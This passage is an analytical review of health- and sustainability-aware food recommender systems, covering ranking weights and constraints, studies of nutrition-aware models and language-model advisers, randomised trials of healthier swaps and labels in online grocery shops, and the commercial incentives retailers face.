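*An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment*, by De Croon, Segovia-Lizano and colleagues, describes an app that used a ranking like this to recommend dishes to a few people in company restaurants in Belgium. Its score gave 65% of the weight to nutrition, 25% to similarity to the person's past choices and 10% to popularity among people with similar habits.

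The nutritional part depended on a questionnaire about the person's diet. If someone ate too little fibre, a dish's fibre counted strongly in its favour, with a weight of 5. If they already ate plenty, the weight was 0. Two dietitians helped set these weights. Before scoring, the app removed dishes that contained the person's allergens and dishes it had recommended in the previous three days. A "why" button explained each recommendation in terms of the person's nutritional profile and past choices and the dish's popularity.

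In the main study, 136 employees of a pharmaceutical company used the app, and 41 of them completed all seven weeks and the final questionnaires. Of these, 33 found the explanations adequate, but only 22 said the recommendations matched their tastes. Some people apparently understood why the app recommended a dish but didn't find it appealing.

Even 22 out of 41 is probably too favourable a result, because the people who stayed were the most motivated and pandemic restrictions meant that some orders were simulated. Afterwards, a few participants got more of their carbohydrates from vegetables and fewer relied on potatoes, rice and pasta, but the study had no comparison group.

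Many also found the advice monotonous, because the restaurant offered only 10 to 20 dishes a day and a person's nutritional needs change little from day to day. A supermarket has more to choose from, but giving health a heavy weight in the ranking could make its recommendations repetitive too.

### A minimum instead of a weight

A hard constraint expresses the trade-off as a limit. The shop could maximise purchases while keeping exposure-weighted health at 0.65 or above. Three of the six possible orders of the three snacks meet this limit, and of those, the order apples, crisps, nuts sells the most. Setting λ = 0.3 produced the same order. Uber Eats' ranking uses the same link between minimums and weights.

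The constraint is easier to explain to outsiders and harder to game by rescaling the relevance numbers. It also prevents a good score on one aim from making up for a bad one on another. Suppose a shop gives relevance a weight of 0.5, and health and greenness 0.25 each. A cola with scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.65 overall, and milk with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.60. The cola ranks higher because sugar has a small carbon footprint. Separate minimums for health and greenness would prevent this.

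A constraint can also fail because no ranking satisfies it. No order of these snacks scores above 0.70, so a minimum of 0.75 would leave the system with nothing to show unless the engineers had written a fallback. The reviewer should ask how often the system uses the fallback, because a minimum that it drops on half of all pages does not reliably constrain the ranking.

It also matters whether the minimum applies to every page or to the average page. A shop whose pages only have to average 0.58 could show apples first to half its customers and crisps first to the other half. To lose the fewest sales, it would keep crisps on top for the customers who buy the most of them, and those customers may well have the most to gain from seeing apples first.

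### Health information in training

The next step is to give the model health information while it learns. Jansen and Bennin did this with three kinds of model:

- **A popularity baseline** recommends the best-selling products to everyone.
- **A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM)** is a neural network with two layers. It compresses each customer's purchases into hidden features and learns to reconstruct the purchases from them.
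- **VBCAR**, a model designed for groceries, learns from sets of three: a customer and two products that the customer bought together.

They trained four versions of each model, using purchases alone, purchases and health, purchases and sustainability, or all three. They measured health by Nutri-Score grade and sustainability by whether a product had an organic label. In the RBM and VBCAR, these measures were extra numbers in each product's description. One dataset came from Instacart in 2017 and the other from a large Dutch supermarket chain in late 2021. The table gives precision, the percentage of recommended products that the customer bought, for the larger of the two samples they took from each dataset.

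| Model and data | Purchases only | With health | With organic label | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, Instacart | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Popularity, Dutch | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| RBM, Instacart | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| RBM, Dutch | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| VBCAR, Instacart | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| VBCAR, Dutch | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 93.6 |

VBCAR was by far the most accurate, but its comparison with the RBM is imperfect because VBCAR was tested on later baskets and the RBM on a random selection of purchases.

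Adding health or organic labels made almost no difference to accuracy. Jansen and Bennin conclude that a shop can promote healthier and more sustainable food without a significant drop in performance. Their results don't support a conclusion this strong, because most of the labels were invented. The Instacart data had no Nutri-Scores or organic labels, so the researchers assigned both at random. The Dutch data had real Nutri-Scores but organic information for only 581 of 12,818 products, so they randomly gave half of all products an organic label. A random label contains no information about what people buy, so one would expect accuracy to stay the same.

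The one real set of labels gave a more mixed result in the smaller Dutch sample. With health information, VBCAR's precision rose from 74.6% to 82.1%, but its recall, the share of the customer's purchases that it recommended, fell from 55.9% to 41.4%. The larger sample showed no such change, so the shift may be noise.

The significance tests are inconclusive because they pooled both datasets and both sample sizes, which left only four numbers for each version of a model. For VBCAR with health information, the 95% range for the change in precision extends about 16 percentage points on one side of zero and 20 on the other.

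Better labels would not fix the deeper problem that these models use health only to predict purchases and are not rewarded for recommending a healthier product. If a customer buys mostly grade E products, the label helps the model find more of them.

### Why matching past purchases is the wrong test

All four of Jansen and Bennin's measures compare the recommendations with what people bought. Jansen and Bennin assume that recommending healthier products will improve diets, and they call for tests in a real or simulated shop.

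Suppose a customer's hidden basket contains white bread, cola, crisps and apples. A system that recommends exactly those four products gets a precision of 100%, while one that recommends wholemeal bread, sparkling water, nuts and apples gets 25%. Following the first system's recommendations wouldn't change the customer's diet. The second system's recommendations might have improved it, or the customer might have ignored three of the four. It's impossible to tell which from past purchases, because the customer never saw the second list.

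A high score therefore shows that a system has learned people's habits, and a moderate drop after adding health to the ranking may mean that it has started to recommend something different. The shop has to show the list to customers to learn whether the change is useful.

### Several aims in one model

Researchers can also make health one of the model's training objectives. *MOPI-HFRS* (Zhang, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained on American survey data about people's diets and health. Its three objectives are to predict people's food choices, match foods to their health needs, and provide variety. At each training step, the software looks for an adjustment that improves all three. Researchers therefore don't have to choose weights by hand, but this also means that nobody decides how much health should count.

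Vasantlal, Zolla and Zhang (2026), in *MORL-A2C*, added a re-ranker that learns by trial and error. It builds a list of 20 foods one at a time, taking into account what is already on the list. Each food earns one point if the person is known to have eaten it, and half a point if it fits at least one of their health needs. The re-ranker starts by imitating the original ranking and then adjusts its choices to earn more points.

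In the main test, recall fell from 25.6% to 23.6%, while the share of foods that fitted the person's health needs rose from 46% to 70%. In a second test with more nutrients, recall fell from 25.3% to 21.5% and the health figure rose from 65% to 90%. The health gains are large relative to the lost recall, but the health measure is generous. *GLEN-Bench* (2026) counts a food if it shares one required health tag with the user, so a low-salt cake would count in full for someone who needs to cut down on both salt and sugar. The re-ranker was also rewarded for almost exactly what the test measured.

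Vasantlal and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. The re-ranker kept recommending a narrow range of foods, used the same health weight for everyone, and was not tested with real users. They did not compare it with a simple rule, such as moving the foods with the most matching tags to the top, which might have done nearly as well.

They also found a bug in the test code for the original system. When the code looked up recommendations for user 42, for example, it fetched those for the 42nd test record, which usually belonged to a different user. The published recall was 12.7%, and the corrected figure is 25.6%. The healthier re-ranker would have appeared to nearly double accuracy if it had been compared with the published figure. This is a reason for reviewers to ask for the code first when a health-aware system is also reported to be much more accurate.

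### Rewards that look further ahead

A recommendation system that learns by trial and error could in principle serve long-term goals. Suppose that displaying lentils prominently costs a shop 20 cents per customer in the first week, then earns it 5 cents a week because some people start to buy them regularly. A system set to maximise earnings over 12 weeks will promote the lentils, because the expected gain is 11 × 5 − 20 = 35 cents per customer, but one set to maximise earnings over a single week will not.

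A system rewarded for future sales would also learn to recommend a biscuit that people get used to buying, so the reward has to include health too. In the re-ranker of Vasantlal and colleagues, "long-term" means the 20 places on one list, not months of meals. A true long-term reward would require records of the same customers' diets over many months, but a shop only has records of what they buy from it. Dong, Yun and colleagues reviewed 15 systems in *Diet-Related Health Recommender Systems for Patients With Chronic Health Conditions* and found that no study had looked closely at how they affected eating over time.

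Most shops, then, would need a research project to use a long-term reward, but an engineer could try a weighted score or a constraint next month.

### Language models as advisers

Language models can turn a nutritional target into a meal suggestion and explain the suggestion in plain language, but they are less reliable when they alone must ensure that the meal meets the target.

Thapaliya, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UMAMI*, tested this with food images, nutrient records and American survey data. Even when given the correct food records, the small language model Qwen3-8B answered only 56% of nutrient comparisons correctly. Such models did much better when allowed to reason at length. On nutrient questions in general, the best combination of image matching and language model got 92% right, but so did the same image matching with a few fixed rules. Larger models would do better, but a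 shop has no reason to use a language model to compare two amounts of salt.

The benchmark also tests separately whether a suggestion follows the rules and whether the person is likely to eat it. In one task, systems ranked eight foods for a person with given nutrient limits, and Thapaliya and colleagues checked the result against what that person reported eating in a later interview. The most successful system met both tests in 13% of cases, compared with nearly 10% when the foods that passed the rules were ranked at random. The figures are low partly because one day's diet is weak evidence of a person's tastes, but they are still a reason not to assume that a suggestion is useful because it follows the rules.

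A sensible design is to have ordinary software select the candidates and the language model pick from them and explain its choices. *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (2026) describes a system that retrieves foods that would improve the person's score on the Healthy Eating Index, which measures how well a diet follows American guidelines, and instructs the model to recommend only those foods. In a shop, this design would also stop the model from recommending products that are out of stock.

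Meeting nutrition targets can also reduce variety. *MetaPlate* (2026) tested how well several language models could suggest meals that met targets for carbohydrate, protein and fat. Gemma 4 26B came closest to the targets, while Kimi K2 Instruct's meals were more varied but further from them.

If a shop simply tells its assistant to "favour healthy options", it gives health some weight in the ranking without knowing how much. The reviewer can estimate the weight by making the same snack request many times with and without the instruction and checking how often the recommendation changes.

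### How a healthier ranking goes wrong

If the new ranking disappoints, the most likely reason is that people scroll past the healthy products. The exposure-weighted score then goes up while the baskets stay the same. The score can be too high because it is calculated from how often shoppers looked at each position before the change. If they learn that the first position now holds something they don't want, its viewing weight might fall from 1.0 to 0.7, and the new page in the snack example would score 0.61 instead of 0.65. A company should measure the viewing weights again after any large change.

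Manufacturers may also change recipes to rank higher. This is useful if they remove salt or sugar, but under the Ofcom model, a snack bar with a score of 5 can pass by adding about 2 g of fibre per 100 g, without reducing its sugar. A cluster of products just on the passing side of the threshold can be a sign of such changes. A graded score gives manufacturers less reason to aim for one exact number than a pass mark does.

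One health score can't suit everyone. Some people with kidney disease have to limit potassium, so nuts, beans and certain salt substitutes may be bad choices for them. A frail person who is losing weight may need the calories that a general score penalises. Even among the 15 systems for patients that Dong and colleagues reviewed, five used patients' food preferences but not their dietary restrictions.

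Personal health settings solve part of the problem, but they also give the shop medical information about its customers. In *Market2Dish*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2020) inferred conditions such as high blood pressure and obesity from people's posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. This is technically clever, but many customers would be appalled if their supermarket did it. It is much better to let people choose a setting such as "low potassium" themselves, without asking for their diagnosis.

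Making a page healthier can also make it more expensive for customers. If the shop in the snack example had to reach a health score of 0.65 but wanted as much revenue as possible, it would show nuts first, then apples, then crisps. That order scores 0.66 and brings in $392 per 1,000 visitors, more than the original page, but it raises the average price of an item sold from $2.14 to $2.65. The retailer would report a better health score and higher revenue, while poorer customers would pay more or leave. To detect this, the reviewer should compare prices per item and per calorie before and after the change, separately for richer and poorer areas.

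Constant calorie figures and praise for "good" food could reinforce an eating disorder. Sales data won't reveal this harm, because a customer whose baskets get smaller and score better every week looks like a success. None of the systems described here is reported to have been checked for it. A shop can lower the risk by improving the product ranking quietly, without calorie targets or congratulations, and by letting anyone switch the feature off without giving a reason. It should also ask people who have had eating disorders to try the page before launch, and it should not try to diagnose customers from their shopping.

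Finally, sales elsewhere in the shop can offset a gain in one row, so only the whole basket reliably shows the effect of a change. Suppose a healthier snack row sells 30 fewer packets of biscuits, but the checkout prompt, which still uses the old formula, sells 25 more. The team responsible for the row will report a reduction of 30, although the shop sold only 5 fewer packets overall. Similarly, when Alibaba turned off personalisation, customers made up about half of the lost home-page sales through search. Paid placements can also cancel a gain if the shop inserts them after the re-ranking.

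### Who sets the weight

People have to make these choices, because no dataset contains the right value of λ. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which ranks substitute foods for charitable food agencies, found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how well a food fitted people's habits and how healthy it was. Encouragingly, this means many foods do well on both, but the first suggestion can also change with the weights. The paper leaves the weights to a human decision-maker, who should set them according to the recipient's condition.

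Customers have the best claim to decide how much health and sustainability count in the ranking. An app could offer one slider from "my usual" to "healthier" and another for climate. Judging by the grocery delivery experiment, most people probably won't move them, including many of those they would help most, so whoever sets the defaults will make most of the decisions.

The retailer knows its products and can adjust the weight for each category. But the change reduces its margin, by 15% in the snack example, and brands pay it to promote the crisps. A retailer left to itself will probably choose a low λ, or use a high one in a row of recommendations that few people look at.

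A public body has no such conflict, but it would be unwise to legislate a value of λ, because the same value can change one shop's page greatly and another's not at all, depending on how each shop scales its scores. It could instead define the health score and set a minimum for the exposure-weighted result, but a cake shop could not meet a minimum that suits a supermarket. Requiring each shop to improve on its own past results would be more flexible, though the shops that start out worst would have the lowest targets.

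The most workable arrangement is probably for a public body to define the measure, the retailer to choose the method and the default weight, λ, and customers to raise or lower that weight for themselves. Anyone who sets λ to zero should see the original ranking. Any public minimum would have to specify whether these customers count towards the shop's average. If they don't, a shop could meet its target by persuading the customers who buy the most snacks to opt out.

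## Testing whether new recommendations change what people buy

A shop that gives health some weight in its ranking needs an experiment to find out whether people buy the healthier products. The experiment takes more care than the usual A/B test of clicks, because changes in diet are small and shoppers can undo them with other purchases, in the same shop or elsewhere.

### Designing the test

Suppose an online grocer wants to test a prompt that offers a healthier swap whenever someone picks an unhealthy product. It should randomise customers, or whole households where several people share an account, and keep each in the same group throughout. If the software assigns each visit separately, many customers will see the prompt one week and not the next, so the test can't show what happens when people get used to it. The grocer should also train a separate model on each group's sales data, because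 if one model learns from both groups, the new version will gradually affect the control group's recommendations.

The analysis should compare whole baskets and include everyone in the prompt group, even those who declined every swap. People who accept swaps probably ate more healthily to begin with, so comparing only them with the control group would make the prompt look more effective than it is.

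A useful rule for the size of the test is

customers per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest change worth detecting)².

Stuber, Lakerveld and colleagues (2022), in *Nudging customers towards healthier food and beverage purchases*, studied a Dutch online supermarket where the healthy share of a basket had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change at the usual 5% significance level, a test would need 16 × 22², or about 7,700 customers per group. If the grocer also knows what each customer bought before the test, and the correlation between earlier and later baskets is 0.7, the test needs only about half as many.

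The test should run for months, because people may learn to dismiss a prompt they noticed at first. The grocer should record what food customers buy, how much they spend and how often they come back. To track purchases elsewhere, it could ask a sample of customers for receipts or give them an app for scanning the barcodes of their groceries. Piernas, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested an app of this kind in *A Behaviorally Informed Mobile App to Improve the Nutritional Quality*.

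The grocer should publish the main outcome it will measure and its method of analysis before the test starts. If a prompt does nothing and the analyst checks 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

### Swaps for health and for the climate

In *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues registered their trial in advance, named two main outcomes, scored whole baskets and analysed everyone they had randomised. They knew of no earlier trial that tested whether recommending lower-carbon swaps reduces the carbon footprint of what people choose.

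The 1,201 American adults shopped three times, about a week apart, in a simulated online store with 5,550 products. The pictures, names and prices came from the website of a large American grocery chain. Each person had a budget of $50, could spend between $25 and $75, and chose from six groups of food: drinks, boxed and frozen meals, dairy, meat and meat alternatives, soups, and sweets and snacks.

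Everyone saw the ordinary store on the first visit. The researchers then randomly split them into four groups of about 300:

- **Control:** the ordinary store again.
- **Health swaps:** every product carried a nutrition grade of A, B, C, D or F, calculated from its Ofcom score. When someone tried to add a product graded C or worse, the store showed up to eight similar products with an A or B, and more on request.
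- **Climate swaps:** the same, with grades for carbon footprint.
- **Both:** two grades side by side. A suggested product had to be better on at least one and no worse on the other.

The table shows how each group's baskets changed from the first visit to the later two, compared with the control group.

| | Climate swaps | Health swaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps offered per basket | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
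| Share of offers accepted | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| Healthfulness, on a scale from 1 to 100 | +2.4 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Carbon intensity, kg of CO2 equivalent per kg | −3.3 (−39%) | No clear change | −2.8 (−33%) |
| Saturated fat, g per 100 g | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Sugar, g per 100 g | No clear change | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Spending | −$2.30 | −$1.70 | −$1.40 |

The combined version achieved about 85% of the best result on each aim, so a shop would lose little by pursuing both. Climate swaps also made baskets healthier, partly because this store's lower-footprint products tended to have better Ofcom scores. Health swaps had no clear effect on emissions overall, which is not very surprising, since someone who replaces fatty beef mince with lean gets a better health score but still buys beef. None of the swaps clearly changed the amount of salt.

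The effects were similar for younger and older people, regardless of how much they cared about health or the environment. Most participants approved of shops offering health swaps (85%) and climate swaps (77%). All three versions slightly increased negative feelings such as guilt, shame and worry, without increasing positive ones.

The 39% cut is in the average footprint per kilogram, with every product counting equally whatever its size. The basket's total emissions may have fallen by more or less than 39%.

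The participants did not pay for the food. Grummon and colleagues told them that 25 people, or about 2%, would receive the groceries from one of their visits plus whatever they had left of the $50. This gave people some reason to choose what they really wanted, although at the end the researchers replaced the groceries with an extra $50. Half of the participants were aged 18 to 25, and nearly three quarters had a degree. Participants saw the swaps only twice. The health effect was slightly larger the second time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

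The researchers also paid people to return for each visit, so the trial can't show whether the prompts would drive customers to another shop.

### How much of the effect came from the swaps

The trial always combined the labels and swaps, so it could not separate their effects. A rough calculation suggests that the swaps people accepted can't explain most of the improvement.

An average basket had 11.3 products, so raising its average score by 4.7 points meant raising the sum of its products' scores by 4.7 × 11.3, or about 53 points. People in the health group accepted 27% of 2.3 offers, or about 0.6 swaps per basket, so each swap would have had to raise a product's score by about 86 points on a scale from 1 to 100. If each swap had raised a score from 40 to 75, a large but believable improvement, the swaps would account for only about two of the 4.7 points.

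The rest probably came from people who saw the grades and chose an A or B straight away, or who put a product back when the prompt appeared. Grummon and colleagues suspect that the labels had an effect of their own, because only 20% to 30% of the products people first picked had a bad enough grade to trigger an offer. Some shoppers may have picked better grades just to avoid the interruption. A shop that used the prompts without the labels might therefore get a much smaller effect.

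Testing several changes together is reasonable if a company only wants to know whether a new page works, but its engineers learn little about which changes to keep. Nutrition Insight describes a 2025 trial in which 328 people shopped three times. One group's store had traffic-light labels, products sorted by nutritional value, live feedback on the basket and suggestions of healthier products. The average basket improved from a Nutri-Score of C to B, but any one of the four features might have caused most of the improvement.

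### Testing labels, order and swaps separately

Three trials from Belgium, Switzerland and Germany come closer to separating the ingredients, and they disagree about labels.

Elke Godden at the University of Antwerp studied how the design of supermarket websites affects what people buy (Godden, Dens and colleagues, 2025, *Can we improve the healthiness of online food purchases*). Van Rompaey (2025) reports in *Nutri-Score hardly influences online buying behaviour* that the Nutri-Score by itself made little difference, while the order of the products did matter.

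De Bauw, Segovia De La Revilla and colleagues got a better result from labels in *Digital nudges to stimulate healthy and pro-environmental food choices in E-groceries*. They asked 1,000 people in Flanders to imagine buying one meal from a mock shop with 40 products. Some saw a Nutri-Score and an Eco-Score, which grades environmental impact, on each product. Their first choices were more nutritious than those of people who saw no scores, but no better for the environment.

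People then reviewed their baskets, and half of the people had a button that suggested up to three alternatives to a product, each better on one score and no worse on the other. The button reduced the environmental impact of the baskets only when people could also see the scores. Adding an overall score for the basket, or telling people how others of their age and sex had scored, made no further difference.

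The suggestions may look more effective than they were. At this stage, people without the button could change quantities but not swap products, so part of the benefit may have come simply from being able to swap. De Bauw and colleagues also used one-sided significance tests. With the usual two-sided test, the benefit of adding scores to the suggestions is just short of significant in the simplest version, though it remains significant in the other two.

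In *Effects of Digital Food Labels on Healthy Food Choices*, Fuchs, Lian and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to add the Nutri-Score to products on the website of Migros, a large Swiss supermarket chain, so the shop did not have to change anything. The extension also removed discounts and customer ratings. The researchers analysed one shopping session from each of 126 students, who had a chance of winning the products they chose.

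The extension offered no swaps and did not reorder products, so only the label could have caused any improvement, but the evidence of an improvement is weak. An index of how healthy the basket was rose from 54.9 to 59.3 out of 100. The average Nutri-Score and the shares of healthy and unhealthy food also improved, but not significantly. Fuchs and colleagues counted results as significant at the 10% level. If the four measures were independent, a label with no effect would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. The measures overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still too high for the one significant result to be convincing.

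About 29% of the students in the label group did not remember seeing the label. Even noticing it may not be enough to change what people choose. A study described in Nutrition Insight's *Nutri-Score’s colorful labeling draws attention but doesn’t influence healthier choices, study finds* found that coloured labels attracted more attention than grey ones but did not lead to healthier choices.

Swaps did better than labels when researchers tested them separately in the same simulated shop. In *The use of food swaps to encourage healthier online food choices*, offering a swap lowered the nutrient score of people's choices by 9.6 points from an average of 18, and showing the Nutri-Score label lowered it by 3.3. Lower scores are healthier. A message about what other people do had no clear effect. These results don't contradict the calculation for the American trial, because the two shops offered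 swaps in different ways and to different people. But nobody can yet say how much of the benefit a typical shop would get from swaps and how much from labels.

Offering swaps can also change what people buy even if they accept few of them. In *A randomised experiment of health, cost and social norm message frames*, shoppers accepted relatively few swaps, but the energy content of their baskets still fell. Timing and consent, which a retailer could easily vary, may matter too. In *Offering within-category food swaps to reduce energy density of food purchases*, Forwood, Ahern and colleagues (2015) compared offers made when a person picks a product with offers made at the checkout, and asked some people for permission first.

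### Moving products, dishes and restaurants

Reordering a page is closest to what a recommender does, and the results depend on what the researchers reordered. In *Prominent positioning and food swaps are effective interventions*, Koutoukidis, Jebb and colleagues (2019) asked British shoppers to find ten items in a simulated supermarket. For some shoppers, each category listed the products lowest in saturated fat first. Saturated fat supplied 20.7% of the energy in the food they chose, compared with 25.7% without the reordering, according to the Food Standards Agency, a British regulator.

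Zhuo, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) found that listing the products with the smallest environmental impact first in another simulated supermarket had no significant effect, even when a statement at the top of every page explained the order. Only 19.5% of the people who could see the statement later knew how the shop had sorted the products. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that grocery habits may be too ingrained for such a subtle change to shift. The Food Standards Agency adds that the result could be specific to this design.

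People may be more open to suggestion on delivery apps because they often haven't decided what to eat. In the trial reported in *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps* (2024), 4,008 British adults had a £20 budget to spend on a simulated app with nine restaurants. One group paid a clearly marked tax on meat, one saw carbon labels, and one saw the restaurants and dishes with the smallest carbon footprints first. Only changing the display order reduced the footprint of what people chose.

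This is encouraging, but a page with nine restaurants is much easier to reorder than one with several hundred. The measured effect also depends on what the control group sees. *The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected* describes a trial of healthier rankings on a simulated app with 21 restaurants, which the control group saw in random order. A live app already puts the restaurants a customer is most likely to order from at the top. Moving those down would probably change more orders than rearranging a random list, and it would also cost the company more.

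There is little published field evidence on how the order in which items are displayed affects what people buy. The Food Standards Agency describes an experiment in which moving Coca-Cola from the top left of McDonald's electronic ordering screens affected what customers chose. The experiment compared sales before and after the move, so a change in the weather or a promotion could have contributed. No published trial appears to have reordered the options on a live delivery app to improve health, although Uber and Wolt regularly test new display orders for commercial reasons.

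### What happened in a real supermarket

The Dutch trial by Stuber and colleagues is the best available check on the simulations. In August and September 2020, an online supermarket randomly assigned customers to one of four versions of its site for five weeks. After exclusions, the analysis covered 11,775 shoppers who were spending their own money and didn't know about the experiment.

One version put labels on 62% of the healthy products. The labels described the products as tasty, convenient or popular but did not mention health, because shoppers in earlier interviews had distrusted health labels. A second version showed healthier alternatives at the bottom of some unhealthy products' pages, and suggested snack vegetables and dried fruit at the checkout. A third version combined the first two. The table shows the change in the share of healthy food by weight, in percentage points. Only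 the figures in bold are statistically significant.

| | All shoppers | Deprived areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | +0.4 | **+2.4** | **−1.6** |
| Swaps and checkout suggestions | −1.1 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Both | −1.1 | −0.1 | **−2.1** |

None of the versions worked overall. For the version with swaps and checkout suggestions, the 95% range runs from a fall of 2.2 points to no change, which is fairly strong evidence that it did not help.

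The labels seem to have helped in deprived areas and had the opposite effect elsewhere. Stuber and colleagues had designed them for people with lower incomes, and they speculate that better-off shoppers found them patronising. But they registered the trial only in May 2021, eight months after it ended, so readers can't be sure which comparisons they had planned. Another shop should repeat the test before anyone bases a policy on this difference.

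The Dutch swaps were also much weaker than the American ones. They covered only 6% of unhealthy products because staff had to enter them by hand. Shoppers had to open a product's page and scroll to the bottom to see them, whereas the American store interrupted people as they added a product. The software in the Dutch trial assigned people to a version by internet address and reassigned them when they returned, so few customers would have seen the same version for long.

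Even so, effects may be much smaller in real shops than in simulated ones. Tilburg University's *Nudging people in supermarkt application leads to healthier food purchases* describes a laboratory experiment at the university in which 200 students used a mock supermarket app. Healthier products made up 65% to 69% of purchases with prompts and 28% without them. Stuber and colleagues cite an estimate that the effects of labels in physical shops are up to 17 times smaller when the participants are real customers. A reduction of 17 times would shrink the 4.7-point gain from the American swaps to about 0.3 points.

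People in a simulation know they are being watched, and they don't have to feed their children with what they choose. Simulations can also miss effects. Nesta's *Supermarket offers investigating the effect of communicating price promotions* found that removing discounts had no impact in a simulated supermarket, which contradicts real-world evidence. Participants were not spending their own money, as with the imaginary pizza orders.

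*Digital Food Retail* (Fernandez and Raine, 2021) describes an encouraging trial in a setting closer to real shopping. People using an internet shopping site received suggestions of products with less saturated fat as they shopped. Their baskets contained significantly less saturated fat than the control group's, while the amount of food and the money spent did not differ. Retailers would hope for this result, and it suggests that the Dutch trial doesn't settle the matter.

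Some retailers already recommend healthier swaps. Kroger, the largest grocer in the United States, does this through a programme called OptUP, but no published trial appears to have isolated its effect on what customers buy. Kroger could measure that effect without a simulated shop by switching the recommendations on for a random half of its customers.

### What a smaller basket costs the retailer

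The American participants spent $1.40 to $2.30 less with swaps than without them, or about 3% to 5% of the $50 budget. This is good for shoppers, but a retailer has to make up the lost revenue elsewhere.

Suppose an online grocer sells a $50 basket and keeps 25%, or $12.50, after paying for the goods. If picking and delivering the order costs $8, the grocer is left with $4.50.

| | Climate swaps | Health swaps | Both |
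|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in spending | $2.30 | $1.70 | $1.40 |
| Profit lost per order | $0.58 | $0.43 | $0.35 |
| Margin that would make up for it | 26.2% | 25.9% | 25.7% |
| Extra orders that would make up for it | 14.6% | 10.4% | 8.4% |

The grocer could break even by raising its average margin by about one percentage point. This may be feasible, since it can choose to suggest the more profitable healthy products. A reviewer should then check that the swaps still save shoppers money.

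Making up the loss with extra orders is much harder because each one costs $8 to pick and deliver. Without that cost, 3% to 5% more orders would be enough. A grocer whose customers collect their own orders stands to lose less from smaller baskets.

The extra orders could come from customers who stay longer. Suppose that after each order there is a 90% chance that the customer will place another one. The average customer then places 1 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 10 orders. To get 10.4% more orders, the grocer would have to raise the chance to about 90.9%. Even that small increase could be hard to achieve, since when Uber Eats added retention to its objectives, its measure of repeat custom rose by only 0.7%. To detect a change from 90% to 90.9% after a single order, the grocer would need around 16,000 customers in each group.

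The real loss might be smaller than these figures suggest. Grummon and colleagues did not match the prices of the swaps to those of the original products, but a shop could easily do so. They also told participants that winners would keep any unspent money, whereas real customers might spend it on something else in the shop. The loss could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out any money that brands pay to have their crisps suggested.

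Stuber and colleagues found no significant change in revenue, but their data don't support their firm conclusion that the commercial viability of such measures was secure. In the better-off areas, the 95% range for the version with swaps and checkout suggestions runs from a loss of €6.91 per shopper to a gain of €2.90. A supermarket manager would want a much larger trial before treating that version as commercially safe.

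### From buying to eating, and from eating to disease

Grummon and colleagues point out that, in a study that followed people over time, every two-point improvement in diet on the Ofcom scale went with a 14% lower risk of cardiovascular disease. At that rate, a gain of 4.7 points would mean a risk about 30% lower, but there are several reasons not to expect such a large effect from a few prompts on a website.

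The trial measured what people put in a basket, not what they ate. It also covered only six groups of food, without fresh fruit and vegetables, while the 14% figure refers to the whole diet. If these foods supply half of what someone eats, and the real-life effect is a fifth of the simulated one, the diet improves by 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.5 points, and the risk falls by about 3.5%. If the real-life effect is 17 times smaller than the simulated one, the risk falls by about 1%. Both figures assume that the improvement lasts for years and that the better diet causes the lower risk. People who eat well also tend to smoke less and exercise more, and researchers can't fully adjust for these differences.

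Changing what people buy may not change their health. Fernandez and Raine describe an eight-week weight-loss programme in which one group also had groceries ordered online and delivered. That group bought fewer high-fat foods but lost no more weight than the other.

Steen, Helsley and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of supermarket and web-based interventions for improving dietary quality*, worked with a large American supermarket chain and 247 of its shoppers. Dietitians used people's purchase records to advise them in person, and one group also learned to use online tools for shopping and meal planning. The researchers scored how closely people followed DASH, a diet designed to lower blood pressure. After three months, the score had risen by 4.7 points more in the two groups with the full advice than in the control group, which had also received some advice. (The 4.7 points in the swap trial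 were on a different scale.) The online tools accounted for part of this rise, since the group that had them gained 3.8 points more than the group with only the dietitian.

Three months after the advice ended, the difference from the control group was no longer significant. Blood pressure, weight and cholesterol did not differ significantly between the groups at any point. The trial was small and could have missed a modest benefit. But the advice involved six scheduled visits and was far more intensive than anything a recommender does, so a re-ranked page is unlikely to measurably change blood pressure within a few months.

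Researchers could at least measure whether people eat the food they choose. Syfrah lists a trial that began in February 2026 and aims to recruit 600 people, who choose food in a simulated supermarket modelled on Tesco, then buy the same items from the retailer and report what they eat. People often misreport their food, but this design should show how much a change in their shopping changes their diet.

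A trial that measured disease itself would need to be very large. If 5% of people develop heart disease over five years and a better ranking cuts that risk by 3.5%, the trial would need about 250,000 people in each group. A national supermarket chain has enough customers for this. With their consent, it could randomise the ranking they see and let independent researchers link their purchases to medical records.

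## Giving companies reason to pursue health goals

A supermarket could run such a trial, find that a healthier ranking prevents heart disease, and still have good commercial reasons to drop the ranking. The supermarket would bear the cost, while most of the benefit would go to its customers and to whoever pays for their medical care.

### The cost of going first

A healthier ranking can lead customers to buy less, as it did in the American swap trial, and snack brands may advertise elsewhere. Customers who want crisps at the top of the page can switch to a rival's app. Suppose two similar online grocers each make £100 million in profit a year. The table shows one grocer's profit in millions of pounds, using illustrative numbers.

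| This grocer's choice | Rival keeps its old ranking | Rival also changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old ranking | 100 | 104 |
| Changes to a healthier ranking | 90 | 95 |

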